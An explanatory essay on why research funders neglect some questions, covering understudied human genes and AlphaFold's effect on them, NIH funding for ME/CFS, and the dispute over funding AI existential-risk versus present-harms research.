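The biochemist Aled Edwards and five co-authors made this complaint in a 2011 *Nature* article, *Too many roads not taken*. BioWorld reported the article's main finding, that more than 75 percent of research on human proteins still concerned the 10 percent known before scientists mapped the genome.

In a companion paper, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011), the same six researchers counted the papers on each member of several large protein families. One family was the kinases, 518 enzymes that regulate other proteins and include many drug targets. The 50 most popular kinases accounted for 84 percent of kinase research up to 2002, when scientists published the full list. In 2009 the same 50 still accounted for 74 percent, while the 300 least popular accounted for 5 percent.

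Importance may not fully explain why some kinases are studied more than others. Isserlin and colleagues cite experiments in which biologists switched off kinases one at a time and found that most of those essential to cells had received little study. Genetic evidence sometimes changed researchers' priorities. Three obscure kinases became popular within a few years of geneticists linking one to cancer and two to Parkinson's disease.

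A second family, the nuclear receptors, gives better evidence about causes. Scientists discovered about 30 of its 48 members at about the same time in the 1990s, and considered all of them promising drug targets without knowing what they did. Companies then tried to make a chemical probe for every receptor (a compound that switches it on or off so biologists can see what changes), but succeeded with only some. By 2009, each of the 19 most studied receptors had a good probe on the market, compared with 2 of the other 29. Interest in a receptor tended to rise when its probe came out.

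The timing suggests that tools attract research, but Isserlin and colleagues accept that they cannot separate cause from correlation. Suppliers may have stocked probes mainly for receptors that laboratories already wanted to study, and a receptor that readily binds a small molecule may also be a better drug target. In *Roads That Really Need Taking* (2011), Keith Robison thought the correlation was strong but noticed that around the cutoff, receptors with and without probes had almost equally few papers, so having a probe evidently did not guarantee that a receptor would be widely studied.

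### Predicting how much research a gene receives

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, extended the question to human genes in general. They combined 36 data sources and described each gene by 430 physical, chemical and biological features, taken from its sequence or from genome-wide experiments. Complete data existed for 12,948 genes. They trained a machine-learning model on 90 percent of these genes to predict the number of papers about each gene from its features, then used it to predict the number for the other 10 percent. They repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

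The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers of papers. A correlation of 1 would mean the model ranked the genes in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean its ranking was unrelated to the actual one.

| Information given to the model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| Only the 15 most useful features | 0.61 |
| All 430 features and the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
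| All 430 features and the number of papers on related genes in other species | 0.87 |

The 15 most useful features include the gene's length, how much of its product cells make, and how many tissues contain that product. Biologists had long suspected that such features affect how easily researchers could find and handle a gene with older laboratory methods. An abundant protein, for example, is easier to detect than a rare one. Earlier research also contributed to the effect, as genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 made up 16 percent of all genes but accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

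These predictions do not prove that convenience alone made genes popular. Several of the 15 features measure how badly a gene tolerates mutations, which is also a sign that the body needs it. The figure of 0.87 is even weaker evidence about causes, since biologists may study a gene in mice because they are interested in the human version.

Stoeger and colleagues therefore compared attention with separate signs of importance. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to tolerate mutations poorly or to have a statistical association with a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention. Research therefore favors important genes, but by more than these signs would suggest. The gap doesn't prove waste, because a gene five times as likely to matter could still deserve 13 times the work.

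A model that used the 430 features and the dates of the first papers on related genes in other species predicted how much the NIH spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Known links between genes and diseases alone gave a correlation of only 0.43, and adding them to the first model raised its correlation only to 0.73. One would expect disease to make more difference to spending by an agency whose purpose is to improve health. Even the 0.43 may overstate the influence of disease on funding. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, warn that well-studied genes collect more disease links over time because more people are looking for them.

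### Where little-studied genes drop out

Experiments that test nearly every gene at once have not counteracted these habits, though they ought to. To find out why, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) examined 909 such studies in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*. They called a gene a "hit" if an experiment found a statistically significant result for it, and checked which hits appeared in the studies' titles and abstracts.

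In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes were hits in at least one experiment. As a group, these genes had already been studied about as much as human genes in general, so the experiments were detecting obscure genes too. But the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, and these were much better studied than average. Later papers that cited the experiments named 692, which were similarly well studied. The obscure genes were therefore left out between the experiment and the published report, and later researchers seldom returned to them.

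An abstract has no room for hundreds of genes, so authors have to select some. Being a hit is poor evidence that a gene matters, since about nine in ten human genes are hits somewhere. But this doesn't explain why authors so consistently chose familiar genes. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors that other researchers had proposed, and 33 were associated with the choice. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether Addgene, a nonprofit repository, stocked a ready-made piece of DNA for working on the gene. The most informative numerical factor was how many papers had already been published on the gene.

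Papers on less popular genes have tended to receive more citations since 2001, although scientists might reasonably worry that nobody will cite them. This may be partly because scientists publish on an obscure gene only when they have a striking result. For genome-wide experiments, Richardson and colleagues found no significant difference in citations either way, so the scientists who ran them had little to gain from drawing attention to an unfamiliar gene.

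The pattern appeared even with COVID-19, which had no research tradition of its own. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that, early in the pandemic, scientists were overlooking genes that genome-wide data had implicated unless those genes were already well studied. Nobody yet knew how much the ignored genes mattered, and there had been little time for follow-up work to appear.

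### How early ease of study reinforces itself

These findings fit what economists call *path dependence*, in which early and sometimes accidental advantages determine what happens much later. Biologists first found the genes that were easiest to detect. They then developed antibodies, probes and other tools for those genes, which made further experiments cheaper and more likely to work. The experiments produced papers, which helped win grants. As Isserlin and colleagues explain, grant applicants have to relate their plans to existing knowledge and present preliminary results. Reviewers often dismiss a proposal on an unstudied protein as a "fishing expedition".

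A scientist who wants to break this cycle by making a tool struggles to justify the work. Edwards told Jef Akst of The Scientist, in *Q&A: The protein bias* (2011), that scientists usually defend a project by the importance of the protein, which nobody can establish without tools. A tool for an unknown protein also has no commercial value. Dropping the demand for preliminary results does not seem to be enough. Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH grants for exploratory research, which do not require such results, were about as concentrated as the rest of the literature.

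Simple arithmetic shows how a series of reasonable decisions can have a poor result. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, assume that a researcher chooses the project with the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff = chance of success × value of the discovery − cost

Suppose a discovery about a familiar gene is worth 100, one about an obscure gene is worth 200, and either project costs 20. Good tools exist for studying the familiar gene, so that project has a 60 percent chance of success and an expected net value of 40. The obscure gene lacks such tools, which lowers the chance of success to 20 percent and the expected net value to 20, so a reviewer is right to prefer the familiar gene.

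Suppose that for another 100, someone could make tools that raised the obscure gene's chance to 60 percent as well. Each project on it would then return 100, before counting the tools. A laboratory planning a single project would still refuse, because the tools would use up the entire return. But over two projects the obscure gene would return 200 minus 100 for the tools, compared with 80 from the familiar one. These numbers are hypothetical, and if the tools cost more or the discovery were less valuable, the reviewer would be right in the long run too.

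A funder that says a gene was not tractable may be telling the truth, but this is not a complete defense, because tractability depends partly on what earlier funders paid for. The funder also needs to explain why making the tools was not worthwhile, which would be difficult for many genes. Stoeger and colleagues found that no full publication had dealt with 27 percent of human genes, but that data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83 percent of these.

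The defense is stronger when the gene itself is hard to study. Eswaran and colleagues found that little-studied genes tend to be less active, to work in fewer tissues and to have evolved more recently. Laboratory animals may have no version of a recently evolved gene, a problem that a new antibody cannot solve. The popular genes had also changed more slowly during evolution, a sign that mutations in them do more harm, so some of their popularity is probably deserved. Biologists still study difficult genes when they have a strong enough reason. TERT's activity is undetectable in most adult tissues, but scientists have studied the gene heavily because its inactivity there restrains excess cell growth.

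### What happened when a new tool covered nearly every protein

Until recently, the imbalance hardly changed. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured how unequally knowledge was distributed among human proteins, with a statistic economists use for income inequality. Inequality remained high from 2013 to 2022, even though the NIH started a program in 2014 to encourage work on neglected drug targets.

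In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system. Determining one structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, so the release suddenly provided information about proteins that few people had studied. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined proteins from many species. Basic research on proteins that had no experimental structure before the release grew by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one, for which the prediction added little. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40 percent.

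This is good evidence that a missing tool had been holding research back, because the two groups had followed similar trends before the release. But proteins with known structures started with at least nine times as many papers on average, so a very large gap remains. Hill and Stein also found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, though that estimate is imprecise. They suggest that drug developers first need to know what a protein does and whether it affects a disease.

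Sun and colleagues looked at human genes that Stoeger's model had identified as understudied, nearly half of those it covered. Among papers that drew on protein structures, the share dealing with these genes had been falling for years. It stopped falling after 2021 and ended up 3.2 percentage points above the earlier trend. That difference is 29 percent of the 2020 share, so nearly half of the genes had been the subject of only about 11 percent of such papers. AlphaFold may not explain the whole change, because laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic and other AI tools were appearing.

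A new tool can also make research more concentrated. Sun and colleagues argue that whether it does depends on where the tool raises the chance of success most. An older method, molecular replacement, uses known structures as templates, so it mainly helps with proteins that resemble those already solved. AlphaFold helped proportionally more with unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an Innovation Growth Lab analysis suggesting that AlphaFold users submit over 40 percent more novel structures. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) discloses that DeepMind supported the analysis and cautions that it could not rule out scientists crowding into problems that suit AI.

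### The case for concentration

There are good reasons for biologists to keep working on familiar genes rather than study every gene equally. Isserlin and colleagues concede that important questions remain even about well-studied systems, and that often only a scientist with deep technical knowledge of a system can answer them. Their example is a 1983 study of the enzyme ribonuclease P, which found that its RNA, not its protein, catalyzed the reaction. A scientist who switched enzymes every few years would probably have missed this.

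Research on neglected genes has also had successes. Richardson and colleagues used a prototype of their software to look for little-studied genes connected with aging. One of these genes led them to hypothesize that long genes become less active as animals age, and two other groups published similar findings within months.

Such examples cannot show where a funder's next grant would do the most good. Isserlin and colleagues assume that another paper on a popular kinase adds less to our understanding of health than the first papers on a new one. This is plausible for a protein with thousands of papers, but neither they nor Stoeger and colleagues measured it. The studies make a good case for moving some money toward neglected genes, but provide little basis for deciding how much.

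They also give no sign that anyone wanted these genes to remain obscure. The NIH had nothing to lose from a discovery about an unfamiliar kinase, and it paid for a program to encourage such discoveries. Scientists do have a personal interest in continuing work they know, and reviewers from the same field may share it, but preferring familiar research is different from wanting to avoid an answer. Edwards also has a stake in the complaint, as director of a nonprofit that promotes research on medically relevant proteins. Important questions can therefore go unstudied for decades, in a pattern regular enough for a computer to predict, even when no funder has a stake in the result.

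## Chronic fatigue syndrome: when funders say there are too few researchers

The NIH also spends little on myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), and in this case organized patients are demanding the research and have accused the agency of neglect for decades. NIH officials have mostly replied that they would pay for more research if more good scientists applied to do it.

ME/CFS is a long-term illness with physical and cognitive symptoms that get worse after exertion. The review *Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* cites estimates of 836,000 to 2.5 million American patients, about a quarter of them confined to their home or bed. Women get it two to three times as often as men. Nobody knows the cause. *Advancing Research on ME/CFS*, a message from the NIH's neurological institute (NINDS), acknowledges that there is no diagnostic test and no specific approved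 treatment.

### Neglect or a lack of applicants

The patient group #MEAction wrote in *NIH Neglect is a Key Reason for the ME/CFS Crisis* (2020) that the NIH "has deliberately chosen not to invest" in the illness. According to the group, the agency had spent about $5 million a year for two decades before raising the sum to $14 million.

NIH officials blamed a lack of applicants. Cheryl Kitt, deputy director of the NIH center that runs peer review, told a federal advisory committee in 2015 that few people wanted to study ME/CFS and that the applications lacked merit, according to #MEAction's *NIH: ME/CFS research applications are low quality*. The NIH (2016) then analyzed its own grants and found a small pool of investigators, few newcomers from other fields, and no applications for training awards on ME/CFS. It also counted 133 grants since 2007, but it seems to have added up the grants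 active in each year, which would count a five-year grant five times. Only two of the twelve grants listed for 2016 were new.

Walter Koroshetz, then director of the neurological institute, defended the agency at more length in a 2018 letter, which #MEAction's *NIH's Dismissive Response to Mary Gelpi's 50K Petition* reprints. Gelpi, a patient, had collected more than 50,000 signatures on a petition asking for $100 million a year. Koroshetz answered that any scientist could apply for funding three times a year, and that the NIH does not usually set a sum for each disease. Congress had made rare exceptions for HIV, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and opioid addiction. The NIH's institutes can also set money aside for proposals on a stated topic, known as an earmarked call, and had done so for ME/CFS. Gelpi replied that an illness with millions of patients and no approved treatment was surely a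 rare case too.

At least one strong team wanted to do the work. Ron Davis, a Stanford geneticist whose son is severely ill with ME/CFS, submitted two preliminary proposals in March 2015 with senior colleagues from Stanford and Harvard. #MEAction's *Ron Davis on why his NIH proposal was rejected* (2015) reports that they planned to search for biomarkers, measurable signs of the disease, in severely affected patients. The NIH told them not to submit full applications, so the number of full applications understates how many researchers were interested. This doesn't prove that the NIH judged badly, since eminent scientists can write weak proposals.

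### Funding compared with disease burden

Mirin, Dimmock and Jason (2020), in *Research update*, estimated how much the NIH would spend on ME/CFS if it funded the illness as it does others. They used a regression, as Stark and Shah had for gun violence, but with disease burden in place of deaths. Burden usually means years of life lost to early death plus years lived with a disability, weighted by the disability's severity. This is a fairer measure for an illness that disables many people and kills few.

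One estimate puts the burden of ME/CFS at double that of HIV/AIDS and more than half that of breast cancer. In 2017 the illness received about 7 percent of the funding expected for its burden, the largest shortfall of any disease in the NIH's analysis of funding and burden.

The burden estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. Without a biomarker, the number of patients depends on which symptoms a survey requires, and the highest American estimate is three times the lowest. The 2017 burden is also extrapolated from older population data, and it depends on a judgment of how bad a year with ME/CFS is compared with a year with another disease. Yet these doubts affect the size of the gap more than its existence. Even if the true burden was only a third of the estimate, the NIH would still have had to spend nearly five times as much to close the gap, assuming that predicted funding rises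 in proportion to burden. Insurance records also suggest that the illness is common. *Estimating Prevalence, Demographics, and Costs of ME/CFS* used them to estimate that it affects more than twice as many Americans as lupus.

Like the gun violence comparison, the regression does not account for tractability or how other diseases got their funding. #MEAction's *Dimmock, Mirin & Jason*, a summary of an earlier version of the analysis, notes that successful political campaigns have raised funding for some diseases. ME/CFS may look neglected partly because patients with other illnesses lobbied well. Koroshetz could accept the whole calculation and still say that the NIH cannot fund applications it does not receive.

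### How many scientists applied

That reply can be tested against the number of applications to the NIH's special review panel for ME/CFS. Health Rising, a patient blog, obtained figures through freedom of information requests, and a 2026 post on the blog gives more recent ones.

| Years | Applications in each year | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 20, 30, 16, 18, 26 | 22 |
| 2016 | 13 | 13 |
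| 2017–2019 | 8, 8, 9 | 8 |
| 2022–2025 | 11 or 13, 19, 10, 18 | about 15 |

The 2019 figure runs to mid-November, and the blog gives two different numbers for 2022. Even so, Koroshetz was clearly right that applications were scarce. A patients' forum thread, *Trans-NIH ME/CFS Working Group Telebriefings 2020-2021*, reports that he called the number of applications "terribly, terribly small" in a 2020 telebriefing.

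Researchers who did apply had a good chance of being funded. Health Rising's *NIH Right After All?* estimated that the NIH had funded about 20 of the roughly 70 applications the panel reviewed in a little over three years, a success rate of about 29 percent, compared with a usual rate of around 20 percent. In 2018 the panel apparently approved more than half. The blog is critical of the NIH, but it concluded that bias on this panel was no longer the main obstacle.

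These success rates are reassuring only about the proposals that reached the panel. They leave out teams like Davis's that the NIH turned away earlier, scientists who expected a refusal and never applied, and applications that went to other panels. Treating each application fairly also doesn't enlarge a small field. If applications for two diseases succeed at the same rate but one disease attracts ten times as many, it will get ten times as many grants, however many patients each has. Several members of the forum nevertheless sided with the NIH, arguing that patients should raise private money to attract researchers, as groups for other diseases do, instead of expecting special treatment.

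### Telling cause from effect

The NIH's defense may be circular. When there is little money for an illness, few scientists can build a career on it, so there are few established laboratories to train students or collect the early data that reviewers want. The NIH then receives few good applications and makes few grants, which gives the next generation even less reason to enter the field. Quillette's *The Cost of Indifference* (2026) makes the point about careers and quotes the science writer Ed Yong's remark that "a lack of research becomes fodder for further skepticism".

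The work of writing grant proposals can keep a small field from growing. One reader of Health Rising, who had worked in both a large research group and a small one, guessed that each proposal took half a year of somebody's time, which no grant pays for. The large group could spare the time, but the small group wrote its proposals in unpaid overtime, and everyone in it could lose their jobs if a big proposal failed.

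A shortage of scientists could thus be either the cause of low funding or its result, and applications would be few in either case. As with gun research, the response to new money can help show which it is. If a lack of money has kept capable scientists away, a call with earmarked funding should attract good proposals, some from people new to the field, and the number of proposals should stay up as long as the money seems secure.

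The NIH ran something close to this test in 2017 by offering money earmarked for ME/CFS research centers. Health Rising reported that ten groups applied, more than expected, and that some apparently came from outside the usual circle of ME/CFS researchers. The panel for ordinary grants received only eight applications that year. The NIH funded three centers and another group to coordinate their data. It hoped the centers would attract more scientists, but applications for ordinary grants stayed at eight or nine a year until 2019.

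The ten proposals suggest that more teams were willing to work on ME/CFS than the number of ordinary applications indicated. Each of the seven losing groups had planned about three projects, but hardly any of these seem to have become ordinary applications in later years, and the reason is unclear. The groups may have wanted guaranteed money and seen no future in the field without it, or they may have learned from the reviews that their projects were weak. The reviewers' scores for the seven losing proposals would help decide between these explanations. A second call would also help, by showing whether the same groups came back with better plans. But in 2019 Koroshetz said that no such call was in preparation, although he had often said that the field most needed more applications.

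That decision gives some support to #MEAction's use of the word "deliberately", because the NIH knew of the shortage and chose not to repeat the measure that had drawn the most applicants. It does not suggest that the NIH wanted to avoid finding an answer, because the NIH would have gained credit from a treatment.

Lyme disease is a rough comparison. According to Health Rising, its funding was once fairly similar to that of ME/CFS, but in 2019 campaigners won it a separate line in the NIH budget. Federal spending on Lyme and other tick-borne illnesses has since passed $200 million a year. A field can evidently use a great deal of new money, but Lyme researchers had a much clearer place to start because they already knew which bacterium causes the disease.

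### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how much money it would take to bring scientists into a new topic, across medical research as a whole. He studied how scientists responded to the NIH's earmarked calls. For each call, he measured how closely its aims resembled each scientist's past publications, using a text-matching method that gives extra weight to rare terms that both documents use often. He then modeled each scientist's decision to apply as depending on the money available, the likely number of competitors and the similarity of the topic. Comparing the effects of money and similarity shows how much money makes up for a less familiar topic.

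A scientist needed a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which put the increase at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is not a large change. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that virologist, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Moving from virology to ME/CFS could easily be a bigger change.

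Switching to a new subject takes equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also have to learn the subject, and some prefer their old one. Medicine is probably not unusual in this respect, since Gautheron (2023) found that the effort of learning a new subject also shapes how physicists change topics.

The NIH did not choose the topics of its calls at random, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Staff told Myers that they often used calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and those gaps may be in subjects that scientists already dislike. But Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, and the lobbying behind those requests tends to favor diseases with good scientific opportunities.

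Even as a rough guide, the estimate shows why a sensible funder might give a neglected illness a low priority. If an extra $1 million a year is a fourfold increase, the scientist started with about $330,000 a year. The NIH could therefore support four scientists in their current fields for what it would spend to move one. Attracting ten established scientists would cost an extra $10 million a year, about as much as the NIH now spends on ME/CFS in total. A funder can reasonably decline to pay that if it doubts that the newcomers would learn much.

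The estimate also helps explain why a good chance of winning a grant did not fill the ME/CFS panel. Expected funding is the chance of winning multiplied by the size of the grant, so a success rate of 50 percent instead of 20 percent increases it by a factor of 2.5, well short of a factor of four.

But the calculation does not justify leaving a field alone indefinitely. The extra money funds research rather than going to the scientist personally. Myers also found that earmarked calls attracted scientists who were more productive, which may more than offset the calls' additional cost. It should take less extra money to recruit students, who have not yet specialized, and least to recruit people who already want to do the work. The NIH could have started with that last group, which included Davis and the groups that applied to run centers.

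### Research money after long COVID

The pandemic greatly increased interest in illnesses that follow infections. Many people with long COVID have symptoms like those of ME/CFS, and Congress gave the NIH money to study long COVID. The resulting program, RECOVER, has spent its original budget of about $1.5 billion, and the NIH has since added about $600 million, almost all from unused COVID-19 funds. So the NIH was able to build a large research program on a poorly understood chronic illness within a few years when Congress paid for it. But Health Rising, which wanted the money spent, calls the results "a huge disappointment". A funder that worries about spending heavily in a field that isn't ready could cite RECOVER as evidence.

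Little of this money reached ME/CFS. In August 2024, specialists in the illness wrote to the NIH's director about how to carry out congressional language that told the agency to include ME/CFS in RECOVER (*ME/CFS Researcher Letter to Director Bertagnolli*, 2024). Health Rising reported that NIH funding for ME/CFS had dropped 25 percent in four years, after about half of the institutes that had supported the research centers withdrew. The 2026 post cites another patient site, ME/CFS Science, which could trace only about $10 million of the $13 million the NIH reported for 2024, and $9.4 million for 2025.

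Applications had nearly doubled since 2017–2019 while funding fell, so a lack of applicants cannot explain the recent decline. The figures for 2025 are harder to interpret because the Trump administration's cuts disrupted grants for all diseases. That March, the NIH terminated the grant for Columbia University's ME/CFS center, as Fierce Biotech's *'It's just ugly'* reported, but later restored it. The termination was part of a wider withdrawal of federal money from Columbia and had little to do with the merits of the research.

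The best recent evidence on tractability comes from DecodeME, a genetic study led from the University of Edinburgh that drew on more than 26,000 people, according to The Hospitalist. In August 2025 the team reported eight regions of the genome where certain variants were more or less common in people with ME/CFS than in others. These differences give biologists specific places to look, which the field had badly lacked, though they do not identify a cause or a treatment, and each variant changes a person's risk only slightly. Geneticists had used the same method on other diseases for years, but it requires a very large sample, and according to the NIH's 2016 analysis, most ME/CFS studies were too small to generalize from. As with the little-studied genes, low tractability was partly a result of low investment.

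The NIH has a plan for using more money, a research roadmap with eight priority areas that its neurological advisers approved in May 2024, but no funding came with it. In February 2026 Congress ordered the agency to explain how it would carry out the plan, and patient groups asked for $50 million to pay for it. *Congress’ latest 2027 budget drafts mention Long COVID and ME* (Ladyzhets, 2026) reports that a Senate draft released in November partly endorses the plan but leaves out the $50 million. Negotiations will probably continue into January. If Congress does provide the money, researchers' response will be a much better test of research capacity than the three small centers were.

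### Stigma and disagreement about the illness

None of this explains why the field was so small to begin with. For decades many doctors and scientists dismissed ME/CFS as trivial or psychosomatic, as The Scientist's *NIH Tackles Neglected Mystery Illness* recounts. Ian Lipkin directs the Columbia center and has received millions of dollars from the NIH for other research. In *NIH obstacles thwart myalgic encephalomyelitis research* (2019), he recalled that in 2014 a reviewer of one of his grant applications had called the illness psychosomatic.

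Stigma can distort a funder's view of importance, tractability and capacity, though it does not fit neatly under any of these or under funder interest. A reviewer who thinks the patients are not really ill will see little importance in the research. One who thinks the cause is psychological may consider the illness important and still reject a search for biomarkers as hopeless. Young scientists who hear such opinions from their teachers will choose another subject. Both reviewers may be sincere, and the NIH can then truthfully report that experts rated the proposals poorly. To check that judgment, we would need to know whether reviewers without a fixed view of the illness gave the same proposals better scores.

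Patients and researchers also disagree about what kind of research is missing. A large British trial called PACE reported that psychotherapy and graded exercise helped people with ME/CFS. Many patients reject its methods and conclusion, and want research on biological causes instead. The dispute can become personal. One Twitter user quoted in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an analysis of public comments, claimed that almost all ME/CFS researchers were corrupt. When the NIH's neurological institute asked the public in 2019 what discouraged people from entering the field, one reply mentioned both doctors who deny that the illness exists and confrontations with patients (NINDS 2019). Kempner interviewed researchers in other fields who avoided topics for similar reasons.

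Money does not remove this obstacle. The NIH spent eight years and $8 million on its own detailed study of the biology of ME/CFS patients, the kind of research campaigners had long asked for. When the results appeared in February 2024, many patients objected to the claim that "effort preference", or how much effort a person chooses to make, helped explain their fatigue. By September the news site The Sick Times had published *Five reasons why the NIH should retract the “effort preference” claims* (2024).

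## Existential risk or present harms: the dispute over AI research money

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence also disagree about which research is missing, and many distrust the people who fund work in the field. Some study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination by automated decisions, intrusive surveillance and damage to people's jobs. Others study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People on both sides have accused companies or donors of neglecting their questions out of self-interest.

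### Two opposed charges

Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms already happening. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this complaint from the media. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday warnings encourage countries to race to build AI and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate over regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted more attention to known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

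Other critics blame wealthy donors. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had said that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Sacks opposes strict regulation of AI, whereas Gebru and Kaltheuner want more pressure on companies, so people who want opposite policies can make the same complaint about donors.

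The opposite charge is that existential risk receives too little research because the companies building AI profit from not looking into it. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers urged technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The allegation about motive needs separate support. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products, and that in 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Their paper is not a neutral account of the dispute, because one of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

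Executives have taken both sides. Several signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention. An executive's public position is therefore poor evidence of which research the industry wants to avoid. A company could also warn of a distant catastrophe while refusing to pay for studies that might delay its next product. Checking for this requires looking at what companies leave out of their own research.

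### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

The distraction charge includes a testable causal claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

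In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely than a catastrophe. One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance.

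This is good evidence that a few headlines do not stop ordinary readers from worrying about biased algorithms, but Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions rather than grants. Their main outcomes were separate ratings, so participants could worry about everything at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

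Public opinion is probably not why existential risk research gets funded. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. If research on existential risk does displace other work, a small number of donors and officials are more likely to be making those decisions, and neither study examined them.

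Swoboda and colleagues do look at institutions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite evidence that organizations working on AI ethics have kept their funding. They conclude that the distraction charge is largely unsupported, which is fair for legislation but less convincing for research, because funding that held steady might otherwise have grown, as the number of papers on firearms might have after 1996. They also acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, money spent on cleaning training data to reduce bias may do nothing to prevent a future system from escaping human control.

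### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Some philanthropic funders try to make such trade-offs explicit by scoring problems on importance, tractability and *neglectedness*, meaning how few resources a problem already receives. One is Coefficient Giving, a large American funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. The three factors multiply together:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar)

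The first factor is importance, the good that would come from solving the whole problem. The second is tractability, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, the percentage increase in effort that one more dollar buys. Multiplying the three gives the good done per dollar, because the intermediate terms cancel. An extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10 percent but a $1 billion field by only 0.1 percent, so the smaller field scores 100 times as high on neglectedness.

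Tractability has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, where it corresponds to the second and third factors multiplied together. A funder that can estimate this product directly does not need to know how neglected the field is, because neglectedness is a shortcut for estimating it.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend either on developing ways to keep advanced AI under human control or on detecting discrimination in hiring software. Two judges agree that an AI catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm and that discrimination by hiring software does 200. They agree that research on control already has $500 million and research on discrimination has $100 million. They also agree on how much of each problem would be solved by doubling the effort. They disagree only about the probability of a catastrophe, which Judge A puts at 10 percent and Judge B at 0.1 percent. All the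 numbers are hypothetical.

| | Control project, Judge A | Control project, Judge B | Discrimination project, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (expected harm) | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of problem solved by doubling resources | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Increase in resources from $10 million | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Good done | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |

Judge A expects five times as much good from the control project, and Judge B expects twenty times as much from the discrimination project. Whichever project the foundation chooses, one judge can sincerely accuse it of neglecting the better project, even if the foundation has no stake in either result.

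With these numbers, the projects are equally good if the probability of a catastrophe is 2 percent. Someone who puts it at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent would both choose the control project, despite their disagreement. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. At that probability the control project would be better, but if doubling the field's resources solved only 2 percent of the problem, the break-even probability would rise to 5 percent and the projects would tie.

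Values affect the calculation too. The 100,000 units might cover only people alive today. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could multiply the harm by a thousand. The break-even probability would then fall to 0.002 percent, and even Judge B would choose the control project.

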